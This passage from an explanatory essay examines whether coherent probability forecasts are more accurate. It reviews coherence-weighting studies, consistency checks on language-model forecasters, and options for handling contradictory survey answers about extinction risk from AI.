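| Humanity survives | 0.0125 | 0.01125 | 0.00125 |

The smallest improvement, 0.00125, equals the squared distance between the two pairs. The gain is always at least the distance to the nearest coherent set, provided that the analyst uses the distance that matches the scoring rule. The 7.1% from KL divergence guarantees a better logarithmic score, but on squared error it would do worse than the original answers if AI caused extinction.

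The guarantee covers the combined error of the two answers, so either one can get worse. If humanity survives, changing the total from 5% to 7.5% makes that answer less accurate, but the AI answer improves by more. The theorem also allows a coherent person to be less accurate than an incoherent one. A coherent respondent who gives 40% and 50% would have a combined error of 0.41 if humanity survives, about 33 times that of the respondent who contradicted themselves.

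*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* notes that exactly the same sets of probabilities count as coherent under the betting and scoring arguments. Neither argument shows that coherent people know more about the world.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

Early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, think those studies had too few participants to detect one. The studies also let overestimates and underestimates cancel out when measuring coherence but not when measuring accuracy. Later work did find a link. For example, Collins and colleagues cite *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) for the finding that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on measures of logical coherence.

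If coherent people are more accurate, giving them more weight should improve a group's average. In *coherence weighting*, an analyst first corrects each person's answers by moving them to the nearest coherent set, then gives less weight to people whose answers had to move further. In the largest test, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues used nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. They found that weighting made the results significantly more accurate than correction alone.

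A much smaller study helps explain why this works. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues improved on a simple average by up to 30%. One of their datasets came from 58 psychology students who judged related statements on 60 topics. For example, they judged whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. Some students saw the statements on a topic together, while others saw them far apart.

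When Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers, weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. The comparison was with an equal-weighted average of already corrected answers, so the improvement came from the weights alone. The weights worked better when the related statements were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers without remembering the earlier ones, but a student who is guessing probably won't. When the statements appear together, students who are guessing can make their answers coherent too.

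When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their coherence on the *other* 59 topics, the gains became small and erratic for statements shown far apart and almost disappeared for statements shown together. So coherence on a question suggested that a student knew the answer to it, but was a poor guide to whether they would do well on other questions.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people worked out missing probabilities about two species of turtle. The correct answers followed from the information given, so anyone who reasoned coherently from it would also be correct. Weighting helped here too, as it had in earlier studies of similar statistical problems, including a 2018 study by Mandel and colleagues.

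*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. A blog post of the same name adds that the useful tasks include some that require reasoning with probabilities and applying decision rules, and that the test is especially good at identifying the worst forecasters. The 75% is for the whole test, so it doesn't show how much coherence contributes.

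### Consistency checks on language models

Language models suit this research because they can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested eight models with ten kinds of check. Most versions of the models answered 5,000 sets of related questions, built from 242 questions on forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles. The outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy.

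They measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This table gives the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error for some of the checks:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Subset rule | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A and B) = P(A)P(B\|A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
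| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, more consistent models were more accurate, but the two checks closest to the usual contradictions about AI risk were among the less informative. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with its forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38.

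They also tried to make a model more consistent by generating related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve accuracy. The result is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions. The adjusted forecaster reports only one of the answers, and that answer can get worse even when the total improves.

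Their test allows for small errors by counting a violation only if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, roughly the profit from giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the subset rule in 27% of cases on one set of questions and 18% on the other. The threshold would be too lenient for questions about extinction. Answers of 10% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from all causes have a guaranteed profit of 0.0093, so they would narrowly pass. A respondent who gives 0.9% for AI would pass whatever they gave for all causes, even zero.

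These models are now old. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that current AI forecasting agents rarely fail plain logical checks. FutureSearch therefore looks for answers that are logically compatible but implausible together, such as an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. A reviewing model finds such combinations and revises the forecasts, and FutureSearch measures inconsistency by the average size of the revisions. Across nine agents and 1,430 questions, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The revisions improved all nine agents' scores, four of them significantly.

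The company evaluated its own method, and the evaluation tests more than consistency because the reviewing model also needs knowledge of the world to judge what is plausible. An agent whose forecasts need little revision may simply agree with a well-informed reviewer. The result is good evidence that such a review helps with questions that resolve within weeks or months, but weaker evidence that coherence itself makes forecasts accurate.

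### Questions that nobody can score yet

FutureSearch suggests that consistency could show which agents to trust on questions decades away, since researchers can measure it without waiting for outcomes. But consistency may not predict accuracy on a question about 2100.

Predd and colleagues' guarantee does carry over, because it holds in every outcome and doesn't depend on the date. Anyone who wants to minimise total squared error should prefer 7.5% for both questions to 10% and 5%. However, the guaranteed reduction in error is only 0.00125, which is trivial compared with the difference between people who put the risk from AI at 0.1% and those who put it at 50%.

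The evidence for coherence weighting applies much less well to AI risk. In the study with 60 topics, coherence helped identify students who already knew the answer, but nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. In the turtle experiments, people had all the information they needed to calculate the right answer. Someone with well-founded probabilities for advanced AI, and for extinction given such AI, would also benefit from combining them correctly, but it is hard to tell whose probabilities are well founded.

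Weighting could also favour sceptics for no good reason. One common formula gives each person a weight of e^(−βd), where d is the distance from their answers to the nearest coherent pair and β sets how harsh the penalty is. With a β of 100, the harshest setting Collins and colleagues tried, the respondent who answered 10% and 5% gets a weight of 3%, while the one who answered 0.4% and 0.2% gets 87%. In both cases, the answer that should be no larger than the other is twice as large. Someone who answers 0% to both questions gets full weight, as does someone who answers 99% to both.

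More relevant tests are possible. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over a few years. An analyst could also check whether XPT participants who broke the subset rule or the horizon rule did worse on the tournament's short-range questions, many of which now have answers. Even a clear result from either test might not apply to forecasts of extinction by 2100, which look much further ahead.

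Many language models have already been asked about AI risk, but not in a way that tests whether their answers are coherent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, using ESPAI's general wording. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Each model also gave a range for its estimate and the most likely cause. Kauk did not ask about extinction from all causes, different dates, or the risk assuming advanced AI arrives.

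Adding such questions would be cheap, since Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total. An analyst would need to average several answers from each model before comparing questions, because only about half of the variation among single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings. The rest was variation between runs. The results would still be weak evidence about human respondents. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts.

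### Keep, drop, correct or ask again

Keeping incoherent answers preserves what people said, and individual errors may cancel out in a large group. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* found that supporters of each candidate overestimated that candidate's chances, but the average forecast of more than 19,000 respondents was highly accurate and beat both a prediction market and a poll-based forecast. Errors about AI risk may not cancel out in this way, and nobody can yet check whether they do.

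Dropping incoherent respondents can bias the result even if everyone is equally careful. Random error mostly reverses the answers of people who attribute most of the danger to AI, because their figures for the total risk and the risk from AI are close together.

Suppose half of a large sample believes that the risk of extinction is 8% from AI and 10% from all causes, while the other half believes 0.1% and 1%. Everyone makes independent errors of about a factor of two, as in the earlier illustration of random error. About 41% of the worried half will then break the subset rule, but only 1% of the sceptical half. The averages depend heavily on what the analyst does with these people:

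| | Mean for AI | Mean for all causes | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual beliefs | 4.1% | 5.5% | 74% |
| Keep all answers | 5.1% | 7.0% | 74% |
| Drop incoherent respondents | 2.6% | 6.9% | 38% |
| Correct to the nearest coherent pair | 4.4% | 7.8% | 56% |

Dropping people who gave incoherent answers halves the mean risk from AI, partly because fewer worried respondents remain. Those who remain are also disproportionately people whose errors made their AI answer too low or their total too high. The mean risk from all causes hardly changes, so a reader would conclude that most of the danger comes from something other than AI, although the sample attributes most of it to AI.

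Keeping everyone gives the right share in this example but makes both means too high, because doubling a number adds more than halving it subtracts. Correcting the answers brings the AI mean closer to the truth but makes the total too high. These results depend on the assumed errors. If the contradictions came from people typing numbers at random, dropping those people's answers would be better.

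When few answers are incoherent, dropping them can do only a little harm. McCaslin and colleagues excluded just three events from an average. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues removed the 3.1% of answers in which the probability of a milestone fell over time. If some of those respondents were giving a separate probability for each period, they probably expected the milestone soon, so removing their answers would make the group's forecasts slightly too late.

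Correction is useful when an analyst needs one coherent set of probabilities, for example to calculate the risk from causes other than AI. It can also be used when some answers are missing. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging requires each expert to give coherent answers and to answer every question, and real experts often do neither. But if someone misread a question, correction produces a compromise between answers to two different questions, so an analyst should publish the original answers too.

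Returning the answers to the respondent is the only treatment that can reveal a misreading. It takes more time, and people may choose the quickest fix, such as raising the total to match the AI figure, without reconsidering either number. A good prompt would show both answers, explain why they conflict, and let the respondent change either one. Hess and Levine suggest that people who learn of a contradiction may want to move to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. A survey could offer 7.5% for both, but many respondents would probably accept it just because it was offered.

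A survey can also prevent the contradiction by asking for the total risk of extinction and then for the chance that AI is the cause if extinction happens. Multiplying the two always gives a figure for AI no higher than the total. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports earlier findings that probabilities derived from relative judgments have advantages over direct ones. But a survey that asks only in this way can't show whether a respondent's direct estimate of the risk from AI would have contradicted the total. Researchers who want to know how often people contradict themselves have to ask for both estimates directly first, and keep those answers even if respondents later revise them.
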